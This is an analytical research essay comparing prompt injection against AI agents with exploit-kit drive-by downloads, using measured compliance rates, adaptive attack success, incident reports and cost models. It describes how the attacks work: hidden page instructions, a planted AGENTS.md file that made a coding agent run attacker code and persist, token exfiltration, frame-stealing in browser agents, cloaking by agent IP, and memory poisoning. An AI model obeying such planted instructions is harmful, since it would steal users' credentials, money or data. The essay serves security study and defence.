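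Most of the 11 that Monperrus treated as partial compliance may not have followed any instruction. The code was part of the address in the hidden text, so a crawler that opens every address it finds would have sent the code anyway. OpenAI's crawler left the name blank or sent the unfilled placeholder, which fits that explanation. The experiment ended when somebody reported the hidden text to the company hosting the site.

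TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes another experiment, which counted installations. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to help AI systems read their contents. Researchers collected 8,265 of these and related files from 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. On 120 domains, the files referred to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of those names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted them when installed. A machine at a Fortune 500 company made contact in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

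Those installations are better evidence of exposure than a phrase search, because they happened on real company networks. They were not injections, since nobody had planted the instructions to deceive an agent. Some programmers may have copied the commands by hand, but the installations still show that agents install software from documentation written by strangers, which is the behaviour Zscaler's first attacker was counting on.

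The estimate depends heavily on V, the number of visits. If agents read each of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages ten times a day, an invented figure, and followed 1.6% of the instructions, they would follow about 1,500 a day. If 1.1% of those were meant to run a command or extract a secret, that would be about 17 a day, and most would fail because the agent had no access to anything valuable. With 1,000 visits a day per page, agents would follow about 1,700 such instructions a day. No published figure rules out either visit rate.

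### How often models follow planted text

The 1.6% comes from an experiment in which Khodayari's team took 100 different injected texts from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer and found that the models had followed the injected instruction in 81 trials.

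Small models complied most often, in 4.2% of trials, compared with 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for commercial models of unknown size. The form of the page mattered as much. The average compliance rate was 3.9% when the software reduced the page to plain text (8% for small models), 1.1% when the model received the page's HTML or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% when it received the server's full response. The researchers attribute this to HTML containing clues that a sentence is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

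Compliance rates were low partly because some trials failed, not only because models resisted the attacks. About 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the full-response trials produced an error, usually because the input was too long for the model. Without those trials, the compliance rates would still be low, at about 1.4% and 0.3%. Commercial models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials. In six cases across all the models, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

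The plain-text rate may also be too low because stripping a page to its text would normally remove instructions in headers and comments. If the 100 texts included some of those, the plain-text trials for them contained nothing to obey, and the compliance rate for the rest was higher than 3.9%.

Zscaler tested 26 models with an agent that could make payments. Four (15%) paid the fake licence fee. Two rated the false DeBank site as legitimate, but neither did so when Zscaler gave it the real site for comparison. The 15% is a share of models, not of visits. With only 26 models, the true share could be from about 6% to 34%. Some models have far more users than others, so the share of real agents that would pay could fall outside that range.

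### Attackers who can try again

People who plant text on the web usually write it once, for whatever AI system happens to arrive, and never learn whether it worked. An adaptive attacker tests many versions against a particular model and keeps the best. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be

A(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on the security firm Gray Swan's test of the Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten tries and in 63% after 100. If the tries were independent, those last two rates would be 38% and more than 99%. The tries were therefore not independent, probably because attacks almost always failed in some test situations and succeeded quickly in others. This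 means the success rate for many tries can't be calculated from the rate for one alone.

Attack success also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

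Anthropic also tested its models as browser agents, giving an adaptive attacker 100 tries in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, and with improved safeguards 1.4% did. These are shares of all attacks, so they can't be compared with Gray Swan's 63%, which is the share of situations in which at least one attack succeeded. Each test involved 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, so 1.4% means about 31 to 45 successes in perhaps 22 to 32 environments. At least one attack could have succeeded in every environment, or almost all the successes could have come from a single one.

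Anthropic's later figures are much lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Claude Opus 5 lists no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. Gray Swan's general test, with 15 tries, gave a success rate of 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 browser scenarios resemble real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic tested its own product on scenarios it chose, and outside attackers can invent others.

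| Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models summarising pages, Khodayari and colleagues | Trials | 0.6% |
| Small models, plain text, Khodayari and colleagues | Trials | 8% |
| Fake licence fee, Zscaler | Models that paid | 4 of 26 |
| Opus 4.5 in a browser, with safeguards, Anthropic | Attacks | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.5, The Decoder | Success within 100 tries | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards, VentureBeat | Success within 200 tries | 78.6% |
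| Opus 5 in a browser, The Decoder | Scenarios | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, general test, The Decoder | Success within 15 tries | 2.0% |

The right rate for the estimate depends on the attacker. The rates for planted text, which are close to 1% for most models, are the right choice for the text now on the web. The adaptive rates are a better guide for a criminal who can test attacks on the product that victims use. Exploit-kit authors did similar testing when they checked new versions of their code against antivirus scanners.

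### Confirmed victims

The best-documented attack on a user's agent came to light in October 2026. Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious package called function-color. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. The agent got the instruction to install it from a file in the customer's Downloads folder named AGENTS.md, the name programmers use for files that give coding agents directions for a project.

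Nobody knew how the file had got into the downloads folder. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers assumed that the browser had saved it from a website, probably a compromised one. Chrome, Edge and Firefox can all save a file to that folder without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file does not trigger that prompt. If the researchers are right, this was very close to a drive-by download, with the agent in place of the vulnerable plugin.

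Forever Security repeated the attack on isolated machines, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed its own settings so that every later session on that computer would load the attacker's code. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, was harder to attack. The researchers had to write a different file, and about half the time Claude Code then sent its traffic, including the user's login token, through a server they controlled.

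The 90% is nearly 60 times the 1.6% in the summarising experiment. Codex is designed to obey an AGENTS.md file in a folder it trusts, so the attacker did not have to make page text look like an instruction. The attacker's file was also 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines, whereas Codex refused a short request to install a package.

The success rate applies only when the file is already in the folder and the user starts Codex there, having worked there before. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever Security's customers started an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. Without the total number of sessions, we can't calculate what share started there. If, hypothetically, one session in 100 started there and one such folder in 1,000 held a malicious file, a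 90% success rate would produce 9 hijacked sessions per million.

Forever Security stopped the installation, so the attack was confirmed but no loss was. The security company Field Effect described a case that probably went further, in which a session of the coding agent Cursor ran scripts belonging to AMOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. According to an undated post by fixvibecode, the developer had copied a code repository whose configuration led the agent to download the malware, which stole credentials in less than two minutes. That post is a secondhand account, and the instructions came from a repository the developer had chosen to copy, not from a page the agent happened to read.

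Zscaler's own agent made the payments that Mascellino describes, as part of a test. But OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), part of an international database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that attributes financial losses to Zscaler's campaigns. A researcher who counted entries in that database would record victims where the original account describes only a test.

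None of these accounts identifies a person who lost money because an agent obeyed a web page. Such a loss could easily go unnoticed. A ransomware victim sees a demand for payment, but someone whose agent paid $3 for a useless licence key may see only a small charge for software.

### The two kinds of attack side by side

The table compares the figures for agents with those for drive-by downloads.

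| Quantity | Drive-by downloads | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers found pages | Opened them and watched for an infection | Searched for known phrases and checked the matches |
| Share of pages | 0.018% to 0.24%, depending on subject (Google, 2007) | 0.0008% (Common Crawl, October 2025) |
| Who put the attack there | Mostly criminals who had hacked the site | The site's own operator in about 80% of cases |
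| How long it lasted | Exploit domains: median 2.5 hours | 66% of archived pages already had the text a year earlier |
| Visits | Partial estimates from domain lookups | No figure |
| Success rate | 9% to 14% on Blackhole's panels; 4% of all visitors to one Angler server | About 1% for most models with planted text; 0% to 79% with repeated attempts |
| Victims | About 100,000 infections a month from Angler in early 2016 | Isolated cases |
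| Criminal revenue | $10 million to $70 million a year for one Angler operator | No documented payment by a victim |

Google's lowest rate for drive-by pages in 2007 was about 22 times the rate for injected instructions in 2025. The two rates would be equal only if the phrase search had missed about 95% of the injected text. If only instructions to run commands or reveal secrets are counted, the search would have to have missed more than 99.9%.

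The phrase search certainly missed some attacks, because it could find only wording that somebody had already listed. Khodayari's team calls its count a lower bound because the search could miss disguised text and text in other languages. Google's 2007 scanners, described by Provos and Monrose, recognised a drive-by download by its effect on the machine, so they could catch an exploit that nobody had seen before. A phrase search would probably miss the Downloads file, which is written in ordinary engineering prose. Forever Security caught it because the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious.

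The same bias affects the compliance rate. Khodayari's team could test only the texts it had found, which were obvious enough to match a known phrase. Models were probably trained on many similar phrases and resist them better than unfamiliar wording. If the search missed subtler attacks, both the page count and the compliance rate are too low, and multiplying them compounds the underestimate.

Researchers could look for effects instead, by sending a real agent to suspicious pages and watching what it does. An agent running the wrong model would miss attacks that work on others, just as a honeyclient with the wrong plugin would. A model may also react differently each time it reads the same page. If an instruction works 1% of the time, a researcher would have to open the page about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it take effect, whereas Google's virtual machines needed one two-minute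 visit.

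## Whether attacks on AI agents can be industrialised in the same way

Exploit kits became an industry because a customer could buy or rent nearly everything an attack needed. Traffic sellers supplied the victims, the kit identified and attacked the vulnerable ones, its control panel counted the successes, and other criminals paid for access to the infected machines. Criminals who want to hijack AI agents already have some of this. Many agents are easy to identify, and sellers on criminal forums advertise injection tools by subscription. In 2026 these criminals still lacked a large supply of agents to attack and a proven way to make money from each one.

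### The supply of agents

In November 2026 about one website visitor in 500 was an AI agent, according to *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026). Packer runs a service that detects bots and agents for websites, and he counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days. Bots made up 44% of them, so agents were about 0.35% of the visitors who were not bots. His few dozen customers probably signed up because bots were troubling them, so the sample is not random. But he had a commercial reason to find many agents, which makes his low count more credible.

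Data from Clarity, Microsoft's analytics service, provide a rough check. It recorded 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 sites, or about 23 per site, in a period ending on September 9. Packer calculated that agents would account for about 0.05% of sessions if those sites averaged 50,000 sessions a month, and about 0.25% if they averaged 10,000. He guessed the averages, and Clarity recognised only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

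Larger figures for "AI agent traffic" mostly count requests from other AI bots, such as crawlers that copy pages in bulk. The security company DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests between July and September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Two of Meta's crawlers made 12.4 billion of them. Agents that act for a user through a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of that month's AI requests if September had a third of the quarter's traffic.

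Agent traffic is growing quickly from this small base. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. HUMAN's October count was about eight times its August count, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. If agents' share of all visitors rose eightfold again, Packer's 0.2% would become 1.6%.

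Packer counted only assistants that open a page in a full browser. Other programs fetch a page's text for a chatbot without a browser, and they probably read many more pages. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) shows that ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, made 11,100 requests a day to the journal's own website, and Anthropic's Claude-User made 5,100. Commercial models followed planted instructions in 0.6% of summarising trials. If every page those two programs fetched from the site had contained such instructions, and their models had complied at the same rate, they would have followed them about 97 times a day. Most of those successes would only have spoiled an answer, which is useful to someone promoting a product but of little use to a thief.

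One argument that attacks on agents will be industrialised is that a few companies run most agents. In HUMAN's October data, Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September, made 59% of agent requests, and three OpenAI agents made about 30%. An attacker whose text worked on both Meta's and OpenAI's agents could reach nearly 90% of requests. Exploit kits needed half a dozen exploits to cover a much more varied population of computers.

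The mix of agents changes quickly, however. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that Perplexity's Comet browser accounted for 47.1% of agent traffic in July and 3.6% in October. Comet's own requests fell by only about 30% between August and October, so an attacker who had specialised in it would still have had targets, though few compared with the rest of the market. OpenAI discontinued its Atlas browser in August, after it had accounted for 15.5% of traffic in July. Old Java flaws, by contrast, kept working on a large share of computers for more than a year.

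### Recognising an agent

An exploit kit had to run a script to find out which plugins a visitor had, whereas many AI systems identify themselves. Requests from ChatGPT-User and Claude-User include those names, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish the internet addresses the requests come from so that site owners can spot impostors. An attacker could use the same lists to send hidden instructions to these systems and a harmless page to everyone else.

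Agents that use an ordinary browser are harder to identify. Meta says that Muse's browsing will appear as the user's own activity. Muse can sign its requests so that a site can verify them, but on November 10 half of its requests on DataDome's network were unsigned. Muse also works from a virtual machine in a data centre, and 99.3% of the requests in a DataDome sample came from cloud addresses, which few human visitors use. An extension such as Claude's for Chrome runs on the user's own computer and probably gives fewer clues. HUMAN identifies agents partly by their behaviour, and a capable attacker could try to do the same.

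An attacker who can recognise agents can easily cloak an attack by showing it only to them. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a site could give injected instructions only to particular agents, and that Common Crawl, the archive they searched, would then hold the harmless version. They raise this as a limit of their method and do not claim to have seen it happen. Still, this limit makes their count least informative about professional criminals, who would have the most reason to hide.

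Developers of AI agents can observe such attacks better than anyone could observe exploit kits. Google's scanners had to imitate the kits' victims and often failed, but a company that hosts an agent receives the same page as the victim. A careful attacker could hide a malicious page from every outside researcher by serving it only to requests from OpenAI's addresses, which researchers can't use even if they copy ChatGPT's name. OpenAI could still inspect what its own servers received. This advantage depends on the company keeping and examining those pages, and it is smaller for an agent that runs on the user's own machine.

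### How reliably an attack works

In the MalwareLab tests, each exploit in a kit either worked every time on a given machine or never did. Instructions planted on web pages succeed about 1% of the time against most models, and the same model may respond differently to the same page on another visit.

Attacks designed by researchers succeed much more often. Mainstream web agents followed malicious prompts 16% to 86% of the time in the WASP benchmark, according to *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026). *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a program learned to write injections by trial and error. Its attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 trained to rank its instructions by source, and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates show what an attacker with time and a fixed target could achieve, but newer models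 have replaced all three. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

Some automated attack methods would be of little use to criminals. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes WebInject, which makes small changes to how a page looks until a model reading a screenshot of it takes the action the attacker wants. WebInject calculates those changes from the model's internal workings, which criminals cannot access for Muse or ChatGPT. Other methods need only the model's replies, so anyone who can use the product can try them.

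Text is also easy to vary. A kit author who wanted to escape an antivirus signature had to alter the packer and test the result, while an attacker can reword a paragraph in seconds or have a language model write a thousand versions. The people now planting instructions make little use of this. Most reuse a few templates, and 99% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found are just instructions to the model to drop its task. Resistance to such familiar text is weak evidence of how models would respond to text written by a professional.

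Low reliability alone would not make attacks on agents unprofitable. An Angler server infected about 4% of its visitors, and on Cisco's figures it made a large profit because visitors were cheap. But a failed injection can alert the user, whereas a failed exploit usually went unnoticed. In the summarising experiment, commercial models pointed out the injection in 201 trials and obeyed it in five, or about 40 warnings for each success. A user who reads a warning can report the page, and the company that runs the agent can find the page in its own records.

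### What a hijacked agent can reach

Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops an attacker's page from reading a bank's page that is open at the same time. An AI agent built into the browser may be able to read both, and an attacker could then get around the rule by injecting an instruction into the agent.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested this at the University of Washington in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They built test websites and asked the agents in seven browsers to summarise pages, fill in boxes and follow directions. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting in which it acts for the user.

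| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages | Reads passwords shown as dots | Followed the test page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes, if logged in | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | no | with permission | no | with permission |
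| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |

A frame is a page embedded in another page, as many advertisements are. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated an attack on Atlas that begins when the user asks for a summary of a page. Hidden text tells the agent to include the contents of a frame from another site and to type the summary into a form, which is then submitted automatically to the attacker. The attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a frame stealing from the page around it. A malicious advertisement could therefore take information from a reputable site, and kit operators already used advertisements to reach large audiences.

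The evidence that agents would fall for this is weaker than the evidence of what would happen if they did. In the basic test, the user asked each agent to do what the page instructed, which partly invited the attack. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete injection attack, and the company has since withdrawn Atlas. The pair found the same preconditions in Gemini, Claude and Comet but no working injection, though they did not try sophisticated ones.

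All seven browsers could show the agent pages as the logged-in user sees them, although the user first had to turn this on for Atlas in Agent Mode. Such access is worth stealing only if people use agents for valuable tasks. HUMAN found that 1.9% of agent requests in October went to checkout and payment pages, down from 2.4% in September, while Clarity found that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. These figures can both be right because a session contains many requests. If sessions averaged 13 requests and a quarter of sessions made a single checkout request each, 1.9% of all requests would be checkout requests.

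The share of sessions matters more to an attacker, since one hijacked checkout is enough. Requests to payment pages also roughly doubled, even though their share fell from 2.4% to 1.9%, because HUMAN's total number of agent requests was about 2.6 times higher in October. A request to a payment page does not mean that the agent bought anything.

In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to sensitive pages, which included logins, payments, shopping carts and forms. Forms received 81% of those requests and login pages about a tenth, so only about 0.9% of all Muse's requests went to a login page. On HUMAN's network in July, before Muse existed, 7% of agent requests went to login pages and 6.4% to account pages.

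A fetcher or a logged-out browser holds little of value, and an agent in a company's cloud has no personal files for ransomware to lock. But an agent with a saved card can lose money, and Clarity's figures suggest that a substantial minority of sessions involve shopping. Coding agents are even more exposed because they run commands on the user's machine. The malicious file in the Downloads folder succeeded with Codex in more than 90% of attempts, and an attacker who can run code on the user's machine can install the same password-stealing malware that exploit kits delivered.

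### What each victim would cost

The price of web traffic gives a rough idea of whether this could pay. Let c be the price of one visit, a the share of visitors that are agents, and r the share of agents that follow the instruction. Then

cost per success = c / (a × r)

In 2012 traffic cost up to $3 per thousand visits, so c is $0.003. The next table uses that price with several success rates, first assuming that every visitor is an agent and then using Packer's figure of one in 500.

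| Share of agents that follow the instruction | Cost per success if all visitors are agents | Cost per success if one visitor in 500 is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as for a good exploit kit | $0.03 | $15 |
| 8%, small models reading plain text | $0.04 | $19 |
| 0.6%, commercial models | $0.50 | $250 |
| 0.2%, all models reading the server's full response | $1.50 | $750 |

These sums are illustrative. The price was for human visitors in 2012, and there is no published price for a visit by an agent. Getting an agent to follow a harmless instruction in a summary is also much easier than getting it to steal. If one hijacked agent in ten can make payments, and half of users refuse when the agent asks for approval, the $0.50 in the second column becomes $10.

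In one of Zscaler's cases, a scam charged $3 for a fake licence key. With only agents as visitors, the scam would cover the cost of its traffic if one in 1,000 paid. With ordinary mixed traffic, half of the agents would have to pay, and even in Zscaler's test only 4 of 26 models did.

The attackers in that case, however, drew visitors from search results instead of buying ordinary traffic, and could make money from the human visitors too. Search is a natural way to reach agents, since 85% of the agent requests in HUMAN's October data went to product and search pages. An attacker who can attract agents through search has to do the work of ranking highly but does not pay for each visit.

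So the share of visitors that are agents probably matters more than the attack's success rate. If agents rose from 0.2% to 2% of ordinary traffic, every figure in the last column would fall by nine tenths. A tenfold improvement in the attack would have the same effect, but developers are working to prevent that while trying hard to increase the number of agents.

### Feedback and tools for sale

A kit's control panel showed customers which exploits worked and in which countries. An attacker who plants instructions could get similar information by giving each version of the text its own code and asking the agent to send the code back, as Monperrus did on his website. Theft gives feedback without extra work, because the attacker receives the money or data.

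Attackers can also buy the same assistant as their victims and try out malicious text on it before an attack, just as kit authors tested new versions against antivirus scanners. Other criminals ran the scanners that kit authors paid for, but tests of a hosted agent take place on the developer's servers, so the developer might notice an account that opens hundreds of near-identical malicious pages. No published figure shows how often developers catch such accounts.

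Tools and services for indirect prompt injection are already on sale. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes closed criminal forums where people develop, refine and advertise them. The techniques on offer include placing instructions in calendar invitations and malicious adverts. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month (Tarre, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, 2026), compared with $500 for a month on a Blackhole server in 2012.

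At $3 per success, a customer would need 50 successes a month to cover a $150 subscription. If 0.6% of agents obeyed, that would take about 8,300 agent visits, or about 4.2 million visitors in ordinary traffic. A customer whose payload earned more per success would need far fewer visits.

The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but they are poor evidence that the tools work. Rapid7, a security company, notes that independent checks of criminal AI tools are limited and that much of the market relies on name recognition. The creator of WormGPT, the best-known tool, shut it down in August 2023, and copycats have sold tools under its name since. Sophos found a knowledge gap on the forums, where people ask each other for help with basic setup as well as attack techniques. Blackhole also began with an advertisement, but researchers soon found its exploits on thousands of hacked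 sites, and nobody has published comparable evidence for an injection service.

Other AI services lower attackers' costs in general. Paubox, citing a report by Hackread, describes one called MessiahGPT, which sells plans from $8 a month and advertises phishing kits, ransomware and help with exploits. Such a service could also write injected instructions, but these already take little effort to write, and making them easier to write would not bring more agents to the page.

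Resale is the part of the exploit kit business with the weakest equivalent in attacks on AI agents. An infected computer stayed infected, so its controller could install other criminals' malware on it for a fee. A hijacked agent usually works for the attacker only until the task ends, though the attack can last longer if the attacker's instructions get into the agent's saved notes. The University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab found that text planted in memory files could be used to attack both the current session and later ones, with results that varied by system and model.

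Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw how a false fact might persist without any injection. They asked Comet which animals a fictional user called Alice liked, and it listed animals from pages on several sites. A phishing page could leave a false phone number for a bank in the agent's memory in the same way, and the user might ask for the number weeks later. The attacker would benefit, but a false memory wouldn't give them access to the computer that they could sell. Code execution would, so an industry with a resale market would be more likely to form around coding agents than around shopping assistants.

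### Defences that resemble the ones used against kits

Google's Safe Browsing list missed most of the domains that served exploits because they vanished quickly. A blocklist should work better against the injected text now on the web, because the text stays up for months and all of the confirmed instances in Common Crawl were on 285 hosts. Blocking whole hosts would be clumsy, though, since site operators placed most of the text themselves, often to protect their own material. A criminal who cloaked pages and changed domains every few hours would defeat the list, as kit operators did.

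Developers can instead scan each page for injected instructions when the agent opens it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests such detectors mainly on injections seen in real use, and pairs each attacked page with a matching page without the attack. Two earlier benchmarks lacked such pairs, so their detection rates may be too high, because a detector could have scored well by noticing some other difference between harmless and malicious pages.

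Some websites block agents. Sites that use HUMAN's product blocked 17.5% of agent traffic in July, nearly twice the share in May. A malicious site would have no reason to block agents. Blocking could protect agents from instructions that strangers leave in comments or listings on reputable sites, but the site owner would lose the agents' business.

User confirmation is the closest equivalent of click-to-play, which made a plugin wait for the user's click. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, agents often stopped simple injections by asking the user before acting. They do not expect this to be enough, because earlier research found that people miss warnings and grow careless when they see many. A plugin prompt on a news page was unexpected, but an agent's prompt arrives during a task the user asked for, so a request to approve a $3 licence may look like part of that task. Based on a user study,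 researchers at the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab argued that conventional permission systems do not suit agents. None of this work gives the share of real attacks that confirmation stops.

Restricting what an agent can do resembles putting a browser in a sandbox. The agent in Firefox AI Mode receives only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicks a button. It cannot type or click, so an injected instruction can distort its summary but can't make it send an email. Claude for Chrome refuses to work on some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google limits Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell how it decides which sites are related or whether an attacker could influence the decision.

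Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains why such limits are hard to add later. An agentic browser connects the user's conversation, the model company's servers, every website the user is logged in to and the rest of the internet. Traditional browsers strictly separate websites from one another, but an agent is useful because it carries information between them.

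Restrictions are the defence that depends least on the model, but they take much more away from users than removing Java did. Few people still used Java in the browser when it was removed, so most lost nothing, whereas people use an agent because it can act on logged-in pages. The least risky browser in the study was also the most limited, and Roesner said in a University of Washington announcement that competitive pressure was pushing companies to release these products. She and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

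Model updates correspond to patches, but the developers of hosted agents have a large advantage over Oracle. Oracle had to wait for each Java user to install a fix, whereas a company that hosts its agent can change the model for every user at once. Gavish describes an even quicker method at Google, where staff can block a new attack without retraining a model by editing central rules about which web addresses and tools the assistant may use. Google also runs simulated attacks with and without each defence, but Gavish does not give the results. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%.

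The opposing argument is that no update removes the weakness. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be "fully solved". A model update makes many attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can test freely may within days find new wording that works.

The permanent weakness makes new attacks possible, but central updates shorten the time in which anyone can sell them. Kit customers earned much of their money from old exploits because so many people had not updated. An injection service aimed at Muse or ChatGPT would have no such outdated users to target, so it would depend on a constant supply of new attacks, as Paunch's expensive Cool kit did. That could support a small, high-priced trade. A mass market like Blackhole's would form more easily around agents that people install and update themselves, or small models that somebody set up once and left running.
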